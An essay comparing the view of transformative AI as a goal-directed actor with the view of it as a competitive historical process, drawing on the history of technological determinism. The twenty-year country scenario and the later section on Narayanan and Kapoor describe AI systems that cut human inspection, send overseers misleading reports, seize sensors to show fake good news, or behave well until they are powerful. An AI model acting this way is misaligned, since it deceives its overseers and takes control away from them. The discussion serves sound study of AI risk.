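# Transformative AI as a Goal-Directed Actor or as a Diffuse Historical Process

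## What does it mean to treat AI as an actor or as a historical process?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Some people who expect it picture an actor, meaning one or more AI systems with goals of their own that could determine how things turn out. Others picture a process in which firms, states, users and machines drive one another to change under competition, and nobody controls the overall direction. Their disagreement revives an older one between technological determinists, who hold that technology develops largely by its own logic and strongly shapes society, and social constructivists, who hold that social groups and their interests shape which technologies arise and what those technologies do.

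The usual definition of transformative AI comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky wanted a term that left aside how closely a machine resembles a human mind, so he defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. In his more detailed version, AI would qualify if it could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It would also qualify if it could do, unaided and at about the same cost as human workers, the work that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages. Surveillance systems or autonomous weapons would qualify too, if they became the main driver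 of the transition. The definition doesn't require AI to have consciousness, emotions or goals, so a person who accepts it can treat AI either as an actor or as a historical process.

The threshold is still vague. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) compared four definitions and found all of them ambiguous. They proposed that the core of every kind of transformation is "practically irreversible" change, which no motivated group could undo with the will, knowledge and resources available. Electricity is an example, because removing it now would probably kill a great many people. If transformative AI is irreversible in this sense, anyone who wants a different outcome has to act before the change is complete.

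### The two views in short

On the **actor view**, the goals of one or more AI systems best explain and predict the outcome. A system counts as goal-directed if an observer can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it chooses actions to bring about some result. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligent AI, takes this view in *The Problem* (2025), arguing that building such systems with "the wrong goals" would be "lethally dangerous". The reasoning is that a system that plans much better than people and aims at something they do not want will probably get it. Laws and markets then matter mainly because they affect who builds the system and when.

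On the **process view**, pressures and interactions among many parties best explain the outcome, and no single party directs it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence "without any coordinated power-seeking" by AI, because machines become the more competitive choice in nearly every role. A decision-maker who keeps humans in those roles falls behind one who does not. This is selection pressure, meaning anything that makes some variants (firms, tools, practices) spread faster than others, whether or not anyone intends the result.

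Alignment, in its narrow sense, means making an AI system do what its developer or user intends. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the word to economies and states, asking how far these satisfy what people want. Much confusion comes from switching between the two senses, since every AI system in a country could be aligned with its owner while the economy as a whole gradually stops serving its citizens. Governance means the laws, institutions and agreements through which people control how others build and use AI.

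### One country, twenty years

In a hypothetical country, firms and ministries begin to hand decisions to AI. At first the systems check invoices and sort benefit claims. By the eighth year they set prices and choose whom to hire, and managers mostly read summaries. By the fourteenth they draft the budget and most regulations, and ministers approve drafts that no one on their staff could have written or can properly check. In the twentieth year there has been no coup, the shops are full, and elections still take place. But voters who want something changed can find no official able to change it, and strikes no longer stop anything.

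If the AI's goals are the cause, the story begins with firms and ministries training their systems on what they could measure, such as profits, claims closed and complaints received. The systems came to aim at good figures. As they grew more capable, human inspection got in the way of that aim, so they drafted rules that reduced inspection and sent ministers the reports most likely to keep the arrangement in place. Citizens lost influence because the systems were pursuing good figures instead. *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021) describes a more extreme version, in which the systems learn to ensure that no one ever reports a problem, and eventually seize the sensors and feed them images of good news.

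If competition is the cause, every AI system does what its owner asks. A board that reviews its AI's decisions is slower than one that doesn't, so it loses contracts. It drops the reviews, and its rivals do the same. Each board might prefer all boards to keep their reviews, but a board that kept them alone would lose business to the others. Ministries face the same pressure from neighbouring states that issue permits faster. Taxes now come mostly from automated firms, so ministers listen to those firms. Replacing any firm or AI model with another would leave the country in much the same place.

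Andrew Critch coined the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for this last feature in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Such a process leads to the same result whichever agents carry it out. Critch gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going, and it hardly matters who is in front. Critch then tells three versions of a story about runaway automation. In the first, managers are automated first; in the second, engineers are; and in the third, banks keep pace instead of falling behind. All three end in human extinction. Because Critch wrote the endings, the stories show only that the idea is coherent, and we would need evidence to know how often real economies behave this way.

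In the competition story, an AI system that faithfully serves its owner might warn the board that dropping reviews will weaken the board's control. The board could still tell it to carry on because it is worried about its rivals. The process view therefore depends on the boards failing to reach a deal with one another. If such deals were easy to reach, faithful AI advisers could help arrange them and the race would stop. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about how hard that bargaining would be.

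Christiano published the alignment-failure story shortly after Critch's and noted how similar they were. In both, people under pressure from rivals delegate to machines they cannot check. Better goals might well have saved the country even under fierce competition, and milder competition might well have saved it even with flawed goals. If so, the flawed goals and the competition are both causes, and anyone who calls one of them *the* cause is treating the other as fixed background.

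### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about actors and processes usually mix up three questions:

- What is an AI system like inside?
- What explains the large-scale outcome?
- Who could have changed it?

Suppose engineers examined every AI system in the country and found real goals in all of them. One system works to keep the port busy, another to shorten hospital queues, and thousands of others pursue similar goals in other offices. None aims to weaken citizens. The systems are goal-directed, but their goals do not explain why citizens became weaker, because a different set of goals would have had the same result.

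The reverse can happen too. *Simulators vs Agents* (Will Petillo, 2025) describes a theory that language models work by simulating patterns in text, which can include the goals and reasoning of human-like characters. On this theory, behaviour can follow a character's goals even though the underlying model has none. If the budget system spent ten years acting as an ambitious official would, a historian could reasonably explain the budgets by that ambition, whatever engineers found inside the system.

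Explaining the loss also doesn't establish who had the power to act. If competition among domestic firms explains it, no single firm could have escaped the pressure, but in year five parliament could have required human review from all firms at once, which would have removed the penalty for being careful. If the pressure came from abroad, parliament would have needed a treaty. The people in Christiano's story face this second situation. For a time they can still shut the machines down, but doing so alone means "military irrelevance". The same problem arises when AI is treated as an actor, because the systems' goals might explain everything while the developers, the only people able to change those goals, had no test that would have revealed them.

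We also can't infer the cause from the remedy. A ban on delegating budgets to AI would have protected citizens in both versions of the story, so its effectiveness is no evidence that the cause was social. Likewise, the fact that retraining would have worked is no evidence that the cause lay in the machine.

In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest official review of AI risk, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) treat loss of control over AI as depending on three separate factors, which are what systems can do, their propensity to use those abilities against human intentions, and the environment in which people deploy them. The environment includes how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access and what it has permission to do. They add that economic incentives and strategic pressures shape deployment and may push deployers to spend less on safeguards. A system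 with a bad goal and no permissions can do little harm, and competition affects how many permissions it gets.

### Choosing a view for a purpose

Both views are models that leave out most of the world. A street map and a geological map of the same city don't contradict each other, and which one is better depends on what it is used for. Critch makes the same point about chemistry and biology as descriptions of the human body. People want at least prediction, explanation and guidance from a model of AI, and the best model for one of these may be poor for another.

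Which view is more useful for prediction depends largely on the scale of the question. To predict what share of the country's firms will have dropped human review by year ten, a forecaster should study costs and market rules, and can mostly ignore what any particular system is like. But market data will not help much in predicting what the tax ministry's system will do on the day officials try to replace it. For that, the forecaster needs to know what the system aims at.

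The explanation of an event depends on what the event is compared with. Suppose one country's citizens lost influence while citizens of a neighboring country, using the same AI products, did not. The explanation must be something that differs between the countries, such as their laws or the strength of their unions. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped develop Critch's concept, recommends looking at monopolies, regulation and its capture by industry, and unions. But if one hospital's system misled its auditors while another vendor's system, under the same contract, did not, market structure is the same in both cases, and the systems' goals are the natural explanation to consider.

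Useful guidance on AI depends on what the people receiving it can change. An engineer at an AI company can change how a model learns but not the world market, and the reverse is nearly true of a legislature. Western University's *We the Doomers* contrasts two Nobel laureates along these lines. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist, worries about artificial agents beyond human control, while Daron Acemoglu, an economist, worries about the weakness of the institutions that ought to direct the technology. The essay finds that both outlooks hold that the institutions meant to control AI are failing to do so. They differ on whether the remedy is to redesign the agent or strengthen the institutions.

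A picture of AI adopted for convenience can also become a habit. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one manifesto from each of three camps: people who fear extinction, people who want faster progress, and critics of AI's present harms. It argues that each camp's story narrows the policies that seem worth considering. One text per camp is enough to show how advocates argue, but not that governments followed them.

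### Harari, the Oxford reply and the tool view

The best-known voice in this public dispute is the historian Yuval Noah Harari. In September 2023, Harari was still calling AI "the first tool in history that can make decisions by itself", as Fortune (2023) reported. But at Davos in January 2026, Harari told leaders that AI is an agent and not just another tool, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). Harari compared AI to a knife that decides for itself whether to make a salad or kill someone, a decision that a person makes with an ordinary knife.

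Anoush Margaryan (2025) had already replied to an earlier version of the claim in *AI is not an agent*, published by the Oxford Internet Institute, which calls Harari's statement erroneous. Margaryan argues that an agent must act with forethought and intention, and monitor and reflect on its own conduct, which machines cannot currently do. Margaryan sees AI as an advanced tool that should stay under human control and serve human purposes, not as a competitor or even a collaborator.

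Harari and Margaryan disagree partly about what "agent" means. Harari calls something an agent if it makes decisions without a person making them, while Margaryan requires much more. A system that refuses a loan with no human involved meets Harari's definition and may not meet Margaryan's, but the applicant is refused either way. Both writers also infer too much from the word. Even if "AI is not an agent" correctly describes the machine, it doesn't follow that "humans are at the helm", because people can lose control of things that have no intentions, such as floods and bank runs.

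Harari treats AI as an actor when describing what the machine is like, but comes close to treating it as a process when explaining how it would gain power and who could stop it. In a 2024 interview, *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, he said that AI is "not one agent" but potentially billions of them, spread through banks, companies, universities and armies. He told Nathan Gardels in *Hollywood Miscasts AI As The Terminator* that the film image of a robot rebellion is misleading, and predicted rule by "AI bureaucrats". When asked whether companies could switch off a dangerous AI, Harari asked how anyone would pull the plug on the Industrial Revolution.

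Margaryan gives a third answer, the **tool view**, which holds that the purposes of the people who use AI best explain its effects on society. Petillo attributes a version of this view, in which AI is "safe by default, dangerous only through misuse", to much of the technology industry, and adds that real systems mix the properties of tools, agents and simulators. On the tool view, people are to blame for what happens in the twenty-year story. Perhaps the owners of large firms wanted a workforce that could not strike, ministers wanted voters who could not interfere, and both groups used AI to get what they wanted.

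The tool view and the process view are easy to confuse because neither requires AI to have goals. The tool view explains the result by somebody's purpose, so an investigator should look for whoever wanted it, whereas on the process view there may be no such person. Every director and minister in the country may have used AI competently and lawfully for ordinary ends, such as balancing a budget, and the citizens' loss of influence served none of those ends. Margaryan's warning that people may grow dependent on their tools and on the logic built into them is close to this worry.

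The practical consequences differ too. Someone who holds the tool view will want to punish misuse and keep a responsible human in charge of each decision. Suppose the country passes a law requiring an official to sign every ruling that an AI drafts. Ministries still compete on speed, so the time allowed for each signature gradually falls from an hour to a few seconds. The official still signs every ruling, but the law has done nothing to reduce the pressure to sign faster.

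## Does technology shape society, or does society shape technology?

Long before computers, people argued about whether machines push societies in directions nobody chose. In 1847 Karl Marx wrote that the hand-mill produces a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill a society of industrial capitalists. His slogan combines the two claims of technological determinism. The first is that technology develops largely by its own logic, so steam power had to follow hand power. The second is that technology strongly shapes society. Someone could accept only the second, believing that Parliament could have refused the railways but that the railways then transformed Britain.

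### Technology with a life of its own

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul, in *The Technological Society*, took the claim that technology shapes society furthest. He was interested in "technique" more than in machines. Technique is the standardising of procedures and behaviour to find the one best method of reaching any result, so it includes a hospital's admission form as much as its scanner. He argued that once people judge every option by its efficiency, the most efficient option wins whoever is in charge. People still choose, but under so much pressure that most make the same choice.

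An obvious objection is that people do sometimes restrain technology. Rachel Carson's book on the dangers of pesticides, *Silent Spring*, came out in 1962, and within about ten years the United States had an Environmental Protection Agency and new laws on clean air and water. Ellul could reply that these victories left the overall direction unchanged. That reply is consistent, but it makes his theory hard to test, because no single victory would be large enough to count against it.

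Lewis Mumford, an American historian of cities and technology, wrote of "the Machine" as something that people serve. He left more room for choice than Ellul did, and held that two kinds of technology have existed side by side since the late Neolithic, an authoritarian kind that is powerful but unstable and a democratic kind that is weaker but more durable. In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) studied the fear of runaway technology as a theme in political thought. He also described a society adrift, in which inventions keep having effects that their makers did not foresee. All three writers were describing a process, but they often wrote as if technology were an actor that drove events. Later critics replied that the historical record contains only people making decisions.

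The economist Robert Heilbroner was more careful in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He believed that the technology of production follows a fixed sequence, and he offered three signs of this: inventors often arrive at the same thing at about the same time; large leaps are rare, and nobody tried to get power from the atom in 1700; and scientists can say in general terms what will be possible in twenty-five or even fifty years. He explained the sequence by arguing that each stage needs the knowledge and skills of the one before. Hero of Alexandria built a small steam engine in antiquity, but an engine that does useful work needs large, accurate iron cylinders, and even James Watt and Matthew Boulton had trouble getting the piston to fit. Heilbroner admitted that he knew of no empirical studies on the question.

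On Marx's second claim, Heilbroner argued that machinery largely determines how people organise work. A steam-powered factory needs supervised workers who arrive at one place at set hours, whereas craftsmen could work at home and at varying times. But machinery doesn't determine who owns the factory, since the Soviet Union called itself socialist and used much the same technology as capitalist countries. He also repeated a warning about engineers who credited the typewriter with bringing women into offices, although Japan had women office workers and hardly used typewriters. He called the position that remains after these doubts "soft determinism", a phrase from William James.

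Even Marx's example is doubtful. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie cites evidence that feudal lords tried to suppress hand-mills because central water-mills made it easier to extract dues from peasants. If so, the lords were choosing which type of mill to allow, based on what served their interests.

Heilbroner also explained why technology can seem to have a will of its own. In a market economy, nobody decides whether society as a whole adopts a machine. Many firms each adopt it because it is profitable, and their combined choices affect everyone as an "impersonal diffuse 'force'". Heilbroner therefore saw determinism as the problem of one historical period, in which societies had unleashed technical change but had barely begun to develop ways to guide it. This account is close to the process view of AI, and it implies that determinism could be true for a time and then stop being true.

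### The bicycle

In the 1980s many sociologists turned against technological determinism, and the bicycle became their standard example. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker (1984) borrowed the rule from the sociology of science that true and false beliefs need the same kind of explanation. Applied to machines, the rule means a historian can't explain a design's success just by saying that it worked, because people first had to agree on what counted as working.

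Pinch and Bijker argue that the bicycle's development looks like a single line only in hindsight. The usual history runs from the early boneshaker through the penny-farthing, with its huge front wheel, to the modern machine. But around 1880 the penny-farthing had serious rivals, such as the Xtraordinary, the Facile and the Club Safety, and manufacturers sold some of them. The usual history treats these as curiosities, yet gives an important place to Lawson's Bicyclette, which failed commercially.

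Pinch and Bijker explain which designs survived by looking at the groups for whom the bicycle meant something. Penny-farthing riders were mostly young men "of means and nerve" who rode for sport. Convention kept women on tricycles until makers began to design bicycles for them. Some anti-cyclists threw stones at riders or pushed sticks into their wheels. A feature was a problem only if some group saw it as one, so different groups pulled the design in different directions.

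The air-filled tyre illustrates how such a dispute ends. According to *The Social Construction*, a set of teaching notes on the case, Dunlop offered the tyre as a cure for vibration. Few people liked it, and sporting cyclists weren't bothered by vibration, but they accepted it once it turned out to be faster. According to *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, the safety bicycle took nineteen years to settle into a stable form.

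The bicycle's history is strong evidence against a single fixed line of development, but weaker evidence that groups could choose any design they liked. Cyclists decided that speed mattered, but whether the air tyre was fast did not depend on them. Pinch and Bijker describe technical development as an alternation of variation and selection, so they agree with many determinists that some designs survive and others die out, but disagree about what determines which ones survive.

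Some groups also have far more say than others in how a technology is designed. Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, argue that constructivists pay too little attention to social structure. A woman who wanted to cycle in 1885 and a company that made bicycles both count as relevant to the bicycle's design, but the company had much more power over it.

### Momentum and the politics of machines

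The historian Thomas Hughes, who studied electric power systems, argued that society can shape a technology fairly easily when it is new, but that the technology shapes society more as it grows. Companies invest in equipment and workers learn skills that fit the system, until changing it costs more than almost anyone will pay. Hughes called this technological momentum. For example, once an American city has spread out to suit cars, its council will find it very hard to create a dense centre where people can walk.

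Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, agreed that societies have by far the most choice when they first introduce a technology. Winner mainly wanted to show how machines can have political effects, and the cases differ in how far anyone intended those effects. In the best-known case, Robert Moses supposedly built low bridges on Long Island to keep out buses, and with them poor and Black visitors. The evidence for Moses's motive comes from a single biography, and other writers now treat the story as an allegation.

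The evidence for the McCormick case is stronger. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on moulding machines for a factory in Chicago. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and the company abandoned them after three years. But unskilled workers could run them, so McCormick no longer needed the skilled men who had organised the union, and the union collapsed. This fits the tool view, because McCormick wanted to break the union and used the machines to do it.

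The tomato harvester fits the process view better. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that saved growers five to seven dollars a ton but cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. In Winner's account, scientists, inventors and companies had each done their ordinary work within a research system that had favoured big agriculture for decades, and he knew of nobody who thought the outcome was a plot.

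Winner also thought that a few technologies leave almost no choice about how people organize around them. Any state with an atom bomb, even a democracy, needs a strict chain of command to control it. Each such claim needs checking separately, because managers may describe an arrangement as technically required when it only suits them.

### Dafoe's account of the dispute

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later joined Google DeepMind, began a doctorate at Cornell hoping to explain long-run trends in history. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, he recalled that people in the department called this technological determinism and said nobody serious believed it. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), he set out to check that claim and to rescue what was worth keeping in the theory.

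Dafoe searched three leading journals on technology and society for "technological determinism" and took the twenty highest-ranked works from each. He describes the phrase as mainly "a critic's term", which scholars use to dismiss certain claims about technology. This doesn't mean that most scholars reject the ideas behind it. A historian who thinks that railways remade America will usually say so without using the phrase, and the search would miss that work.

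Dafoe uses the phrase for a whole family of claims that give technology more independence, or more power over society, than constructivists do. The main members of the family differ over who or what is steering:

- **Technological politics:** designers and their patrons steer, by building their aims into things. The wide boulevards of Paris, for instance, made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot.
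- **Technological momentum:** past investment steers, as Hughes described.
- **Unintended consequences:** nobody steers, and societies spend years adapting to effects they did not foresee.
- **Long-run trends:** some pressure acts on everybody, so that transport gets faster and societies use more energy, century after century, whatever particular people want.

The claim about long-run trends is the most controversial, and the evidence for it depends on the scale of the study. Dafoe cites the historian Thomas Misa, who found that large-scale studies lean towards determinism and small-scale ones towards constructivism. For example, business historians who explain the structure of modern companies tend to treat technology as the main cause, while labour historians pay more attention to what workers could do.

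Constructivists could reply that scholars who work so far from the evidence mistake an abstraction for a cause. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that this criticism is unfair, and compared the situation to a science of waves in which some researchers explain waves by wind and others by rocks falling into the water. Then someone notices that all over the world the water is highest when the Moon is overhead, but can't explain how the Moon causes this. The other researchers would be wrong to dismiss the pattern, though they could fairly ask for a mechanism.

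The comparison shows that both camps could be right, but not that they are, because people who study long periods can also see patterns that aren't there. A historian who surveys five centuries will hardly notice the technologies that people refused or abandoned, just as the usual history of the bicycle leaves out most bicycle designs.

### Military-economic adaptationism

Dafoe's proposed mechanism is military-economic adaptationism, the theory that military and economic competition pushes societies towards whatever technology wins, whatever their members want. Opponents of determinism liked to say that technology merely opens a door and forces nobody to go through it. Dafoe's answer is that competition does the forcing. The argument works only under certain conditions:

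1. At least one group adopts the technology.
2. The technology makes that group richer or stronger in war.
3. The group's gain is a loss to others, because they compete for the same land, customers, capital or security.
4. The others have no way out, such as distance, protection or an agreement that everyone keeps.

When all of these conditions hold, groups must either adopt the technology or lose resources to those that do. Societies then converge on the same technology even if most of their members would have preferred something else. The firms that dropped human review in the story of the twenty-year country faced this choice.

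One willing group is enough to start the process, so refusal by most of the world may not prevent it. Still, the process sometimes fails to start. *Technological inevitability* (2008) disputes the idea that someone will always realise a technology's potential, citing the water-mill, which the ancient world had but never fully developed. Heilbroner suggests that this can happen where labour is cheap or enslaved, because a labour-saving machine then gives its owner little advantage.

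That advantage also needs to be measured by something other than survival, such as output per worker or the range of a gun. If "advantageous" just means "whatever survived", the theory is true by definition and explains nothing.

Competition also leaves many choices unconstrained. A small group can make whatever art it likes, but if it wants its art to be everywhere, it will need money and will have to compete. Dafoe describes layers of selection, with the natural environment on the outside, then military and economic competition, then culture and individual psychology. People can vary the inner layers within the limits set by the outer ones. For example, a civilisation that wins its wars can still fail because it has ruined its soil.

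Wars are rare, however, and most ministers and managers never face an invasion. Dafoe answers this with vicarious selection, an idea from the history of aircraft design. Engineers test model wings in a wind tunnel so that they can reject bad designs without crashing aeroplanes. Governments do something similar when they imagine losing a war and reform the army before anyone attacks.

This explains how competition could shape daily decisions without appearing in the records of those decisions. It also makes the theory harder to test, as Dafoe concedes. A historian who reads the minister's letters will find a belief in national greatness or free markets, and could say that the belief caused the reform. One way to tell the two explanations apart is to find a society whose beliefs favoured refusing such reforms and see what it did when a real threat arrived.

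### Japan and the steamships

Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early 1600s, was such a society. It had firearms when their rule began, but according to Dafoe, the government gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the country had forgotten how. That is an overstatement, since Japanese gunsmiths kept making some matchlocks, but Japan did fall far behind Europe in weapons and remained behind for about two centuries.

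In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived to open Japan to trade, with steamships that could move against the wind and guns that could bombard the shore. He said he would return in a year with more ships. About fifteen years of upheaval followed, ending in the Meiji Restoration of 1868, when a new government took power in the emperor's name. Japan then sent people abroad to learn everything they could about Western industry, and within a few decades it was a major military power.

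The case fits the theory well. Steam power and modern guns had given Western states a large military advantage, which the United States used against Japan in 1853. The sea had previously helped Japan refuse Western demands, but steamships ended that protection. However, Dafoe chose this case for its clarity, and the theory should also explain cases that nobody chose to illustrate it.

China faced a Western threat similar to Japan's. *Best Practices and Elite Belief* (2025) describes China as large, populous and wealthy, yet fundamental economic change came about thirty years later than in Japan. Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng offer a geopolitical explanation, arguing that foreign pressure pushed a small state towards central control and reform but pulled a very large one in conflicting directions.

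Competition can explain why Japan and China both had to respond, but not why China responded thirty years later than Japan. That delay depended on geography and politics, and it harmed China. Japan defeated it in the war of 1894–95 and took Taiwan, the kind of loss that military-economic adaptationism predicts for a country that adapts late.

### How fast competition works

The bigger the advantage a technology gives its adopters, the less time a society has to refuse it. Suppose adopters start with 1% of an economy and grow by 10% a year, while everyone else grows by 5%. The ratio of the adopters' share to everyone else's starts at 1/99 and is multiplied each year by 1.10 ÷ 1.05, or about 1.048. Adopters have half the economy when this ratio reaches 1, which takes ln 99 ÷ ln(1.10 ÷ 1.05) years, or about 99.

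| Growth of adopters | Growth of the rest | Adopters' share after 10 years | Years until adopters have half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 5% | 1.1% | 485 |
| 10% | 5% | 1.6% | 99 |
| 50% | 5% | 26% | 13 |

In the 10% case, adopters have only about 9% of the economy after fifty years. A historian who studied those fifty years would find a society that had mostly kept its own ways. Another who studied 150 years would find that adopters had about 92% of the economy by the end, and might call the result inevitable. Both would be describing the same process, so Misa's pattern could arise even if neither kind of historian made a mistake.

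With growth of 50%, the two historians would soon agree. Thirteen years is about three parliamentary terms, which leaves little time to notice the change, debate it and pass a law. No large economy has ever sustained such growth, so we have no direct experience of the fast case.

This calculation leaves out copying, which would usually speed up the change, and assumes that the gap in growth lasts. It also doesn't show whether those who refused are harmed. Over 99 years at 5% growth, their economy would become about 125 times larger. They would be far richer than their ancestors, even though their rivals would hold half the total. That matters if the rivals can attack them or outbid them for something scarce, such as land, but otherwise they can go on living as they please.

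### Where competition is weak or rivals can agree

If Dafoe is right, societies should adopt new technology more slowly when they have less to fear from one another. *Technological Change and the International System*, by Helen Milner and Sondre Ulvund Solstad, tests this with more than 90,000 observations of how quickly countries took up twenty technologies over two centuries. Countries adopted technologies faster in periods when power was less concentrated, so that more states had serious rivals. This is better evidence than any single case, although many other things also changed between those periods. Military historians could add evidence, but Walton (2019), in *Technological Determinism(s) and the Study of War*, notes that they have generally avoided the subject of determinism.

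Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, objected that modern Britain does not plan its housing in fear of a French invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a lot, but thought it still matters in times of crisis, and he took an example from Hughes. Britain once had many small local power stations, which suited its tradition of local government. It put up with their inefficiency for decades, until the costs became too high during a world war. In 1926 Parliament voted for a national grid.

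Japan also shows what it takes for rivals to agree to restrict a weapon. Before 1600, Japanese warlords fought one another with guns, and any who gave them up alone would have risked defeat. The Tokugawa could restrict firearms because they had beaten the other warlords and could enforce the restrictions on all of them. The restrictions worked as long as everyone who might gain from breaking them lived under Tokugawa control, which Commodore Perry did not.

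An imperfect agreement can still be useful. If taxes and inspections cut the adopters' growth from 10% to 6% a year, while the rest still grow by 5%, the time until adopters have half the economy rises from about 99 years to about 485. Adopters still dominate the economy eventually if the growth gap never closes, but few states or treaties have lasted that long, and people may find a better arrangement in the meantime.

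Whether rivals try to reach an agreement depends partly on whether they think one can work. Dotson (2015) studies how people come to believe that certain technologies are unavoidable, and treats that belief as an obstacle to democratic control. If each government expects the others to adopt a technology whatever happens, it has no reason to negotiate, and they may all adopt something they could have agreed to refuse.

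## Is the course of AI development already fixed?

Whether people can still change the effects of AI is a separate question from whether an actor or a process best explains them. People can sometimes change a process that nobody directs, as a town council does when it installs traffic lights. People who expect the effects to come from an AI system with dangerous goals of its own can still hope that nobody builds it.

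Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, see AI development as a diffuse historical process that people can steer. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect institutions to decide much of what AI does. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, also describe a process that no one directs, but they think its course is set. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they compare humanity to a stream running into a valley and argue that barriers can only delay its arrival.

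Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hold the actor view. They argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people can still refuse to build superintelligent AI, but would lose control of events once it existed. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, was more fatalistic. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts that Vinge declared in 1983 that a machine-driven break in human history was inevitable, and added ten years later that people would stop at nothing to be the first to build superintelligent machines. On this account, competition guarantees that someone will build the machines, which will then determine what happens.

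| | People can steer | The course is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| **Process view** | Narayanan and Kapoor | Barnett and colleagues |
| **Actor view** | Yudkowsky and Soares, before anyone builds superintelligent AI | Vinge; Yudkowsky and Soares, after someone has built it |

The two groups in the top row agree on more than the table suggests. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan write that dangerous AI capabilities will "inevitably" become widely available, probably within months of first appearing. They see room for choice later, when organisations put AI to use and societies prepare for the harm it could do. Mechanize's founders think competition will determine most of those later choices too.

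### Is belief in AI agents a kind of determinism?

Narayanan and Kapoor reject technological determinism, and they treat the idea that AI is an agent shaping its own future as a prime example of it. The example fits even though Marx's steam-mill had no goals, because a superintelligent system that improved itself and pursued its own ends would make both claims of determinism literally true. Technology would develop by its own logic, because the machine would be developing it, and it would then reshape society whatever people wanted.

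They give a second reason in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). A technology's social effects come from complicated interactions between the technology and people, so nobody can predict them from the technology alone. For example, most observers did not foresee how many people would take chatbots as companions, and the widely predicted wave of AI election manipulation did not happen. A forecast that derives the fate of humanity directly from a machine's goals leaves out these interactions.

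The charge of determinism is fair to Yudkowsky and Soares only for the period after a superintelligent system exists. They think that until then the outcome depends on a human decision, which is why they campaign for a ban. Other critics of Narayanan and Kapoor also describe AI as an actor while treating its course as open to human influence. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) describes AI as the first technology able to act on the world with a mind of its own, and concludes that governance and alignment research are urgent. Neither would be much use if the future were fixed. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, but not their rejection of determinism.

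Determinists don't need to believe in AI agents. Fisher and Severini find a strong form of determinism in *The Coming Wave* by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. They say he portrays "technology" as a whole as a giant living out its own fate.

Calling a view determinist also doesn't show that it is false. An epidemiologist who warns that an escaped virus would spread by itself is not claiming that it must escape, and the warning could be correct. So Narayanan and Kapoor need a separate argument that people will keep control of AI. They argue that organisations try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a system that misread its instructions would fail the early trials. But a system that behaved well until it had enough power would pass them. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and think developers can look for it during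 testing and use. Whether they are right depends on what AI systems are like, and we can't learn that from the history of other technologies.

### Why Mechanize's founders think the course is set

Barnett and colleagues begin with the fact that inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope until someone had learned to grind lenses. They call this structure of dependencies the "tech tree" and argue that people discover it rather than design it.

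Barnett and colleagues' first piece of evidence is simultaneous invention, which Heilbroner had used for the same purpose in 1967. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost the same telephone on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues also give a recent example of how quickly invention follows opportunity. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

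These cases show that individual inventors are replaceable. If Hall had become a lawyer, the world would still have had cheap aluminium. But Hall and Héroult both lived in industrial countries that wanted the metal, and neither country tried to do without it. The example is therefore weak evidence about whether a society could refuse an invention.

Comparing isolated societies is a better test, because whole cultures differ. Barnett and colleagues point out that when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated farms, cities on a grid, currency, tax officials and a hereditary nobility. They infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution. Some of the similarities they list are weaker evidence than they look, such as the use of zero, which Europeans had learned from India through Arabic mathematics.

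Barnett and colleagues then describe failed attempts to restrain technology. Catholic monarchs censored the printing press but could not stop Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, but the software spread worldwide and the controls collapsed within five years. Kapoor and Narayanan instead attribute the end of the encryption controls to court rulings and the executive branch. The software's spread surely made the controls harder to defend, but judges and officials still had to decide to drop them.

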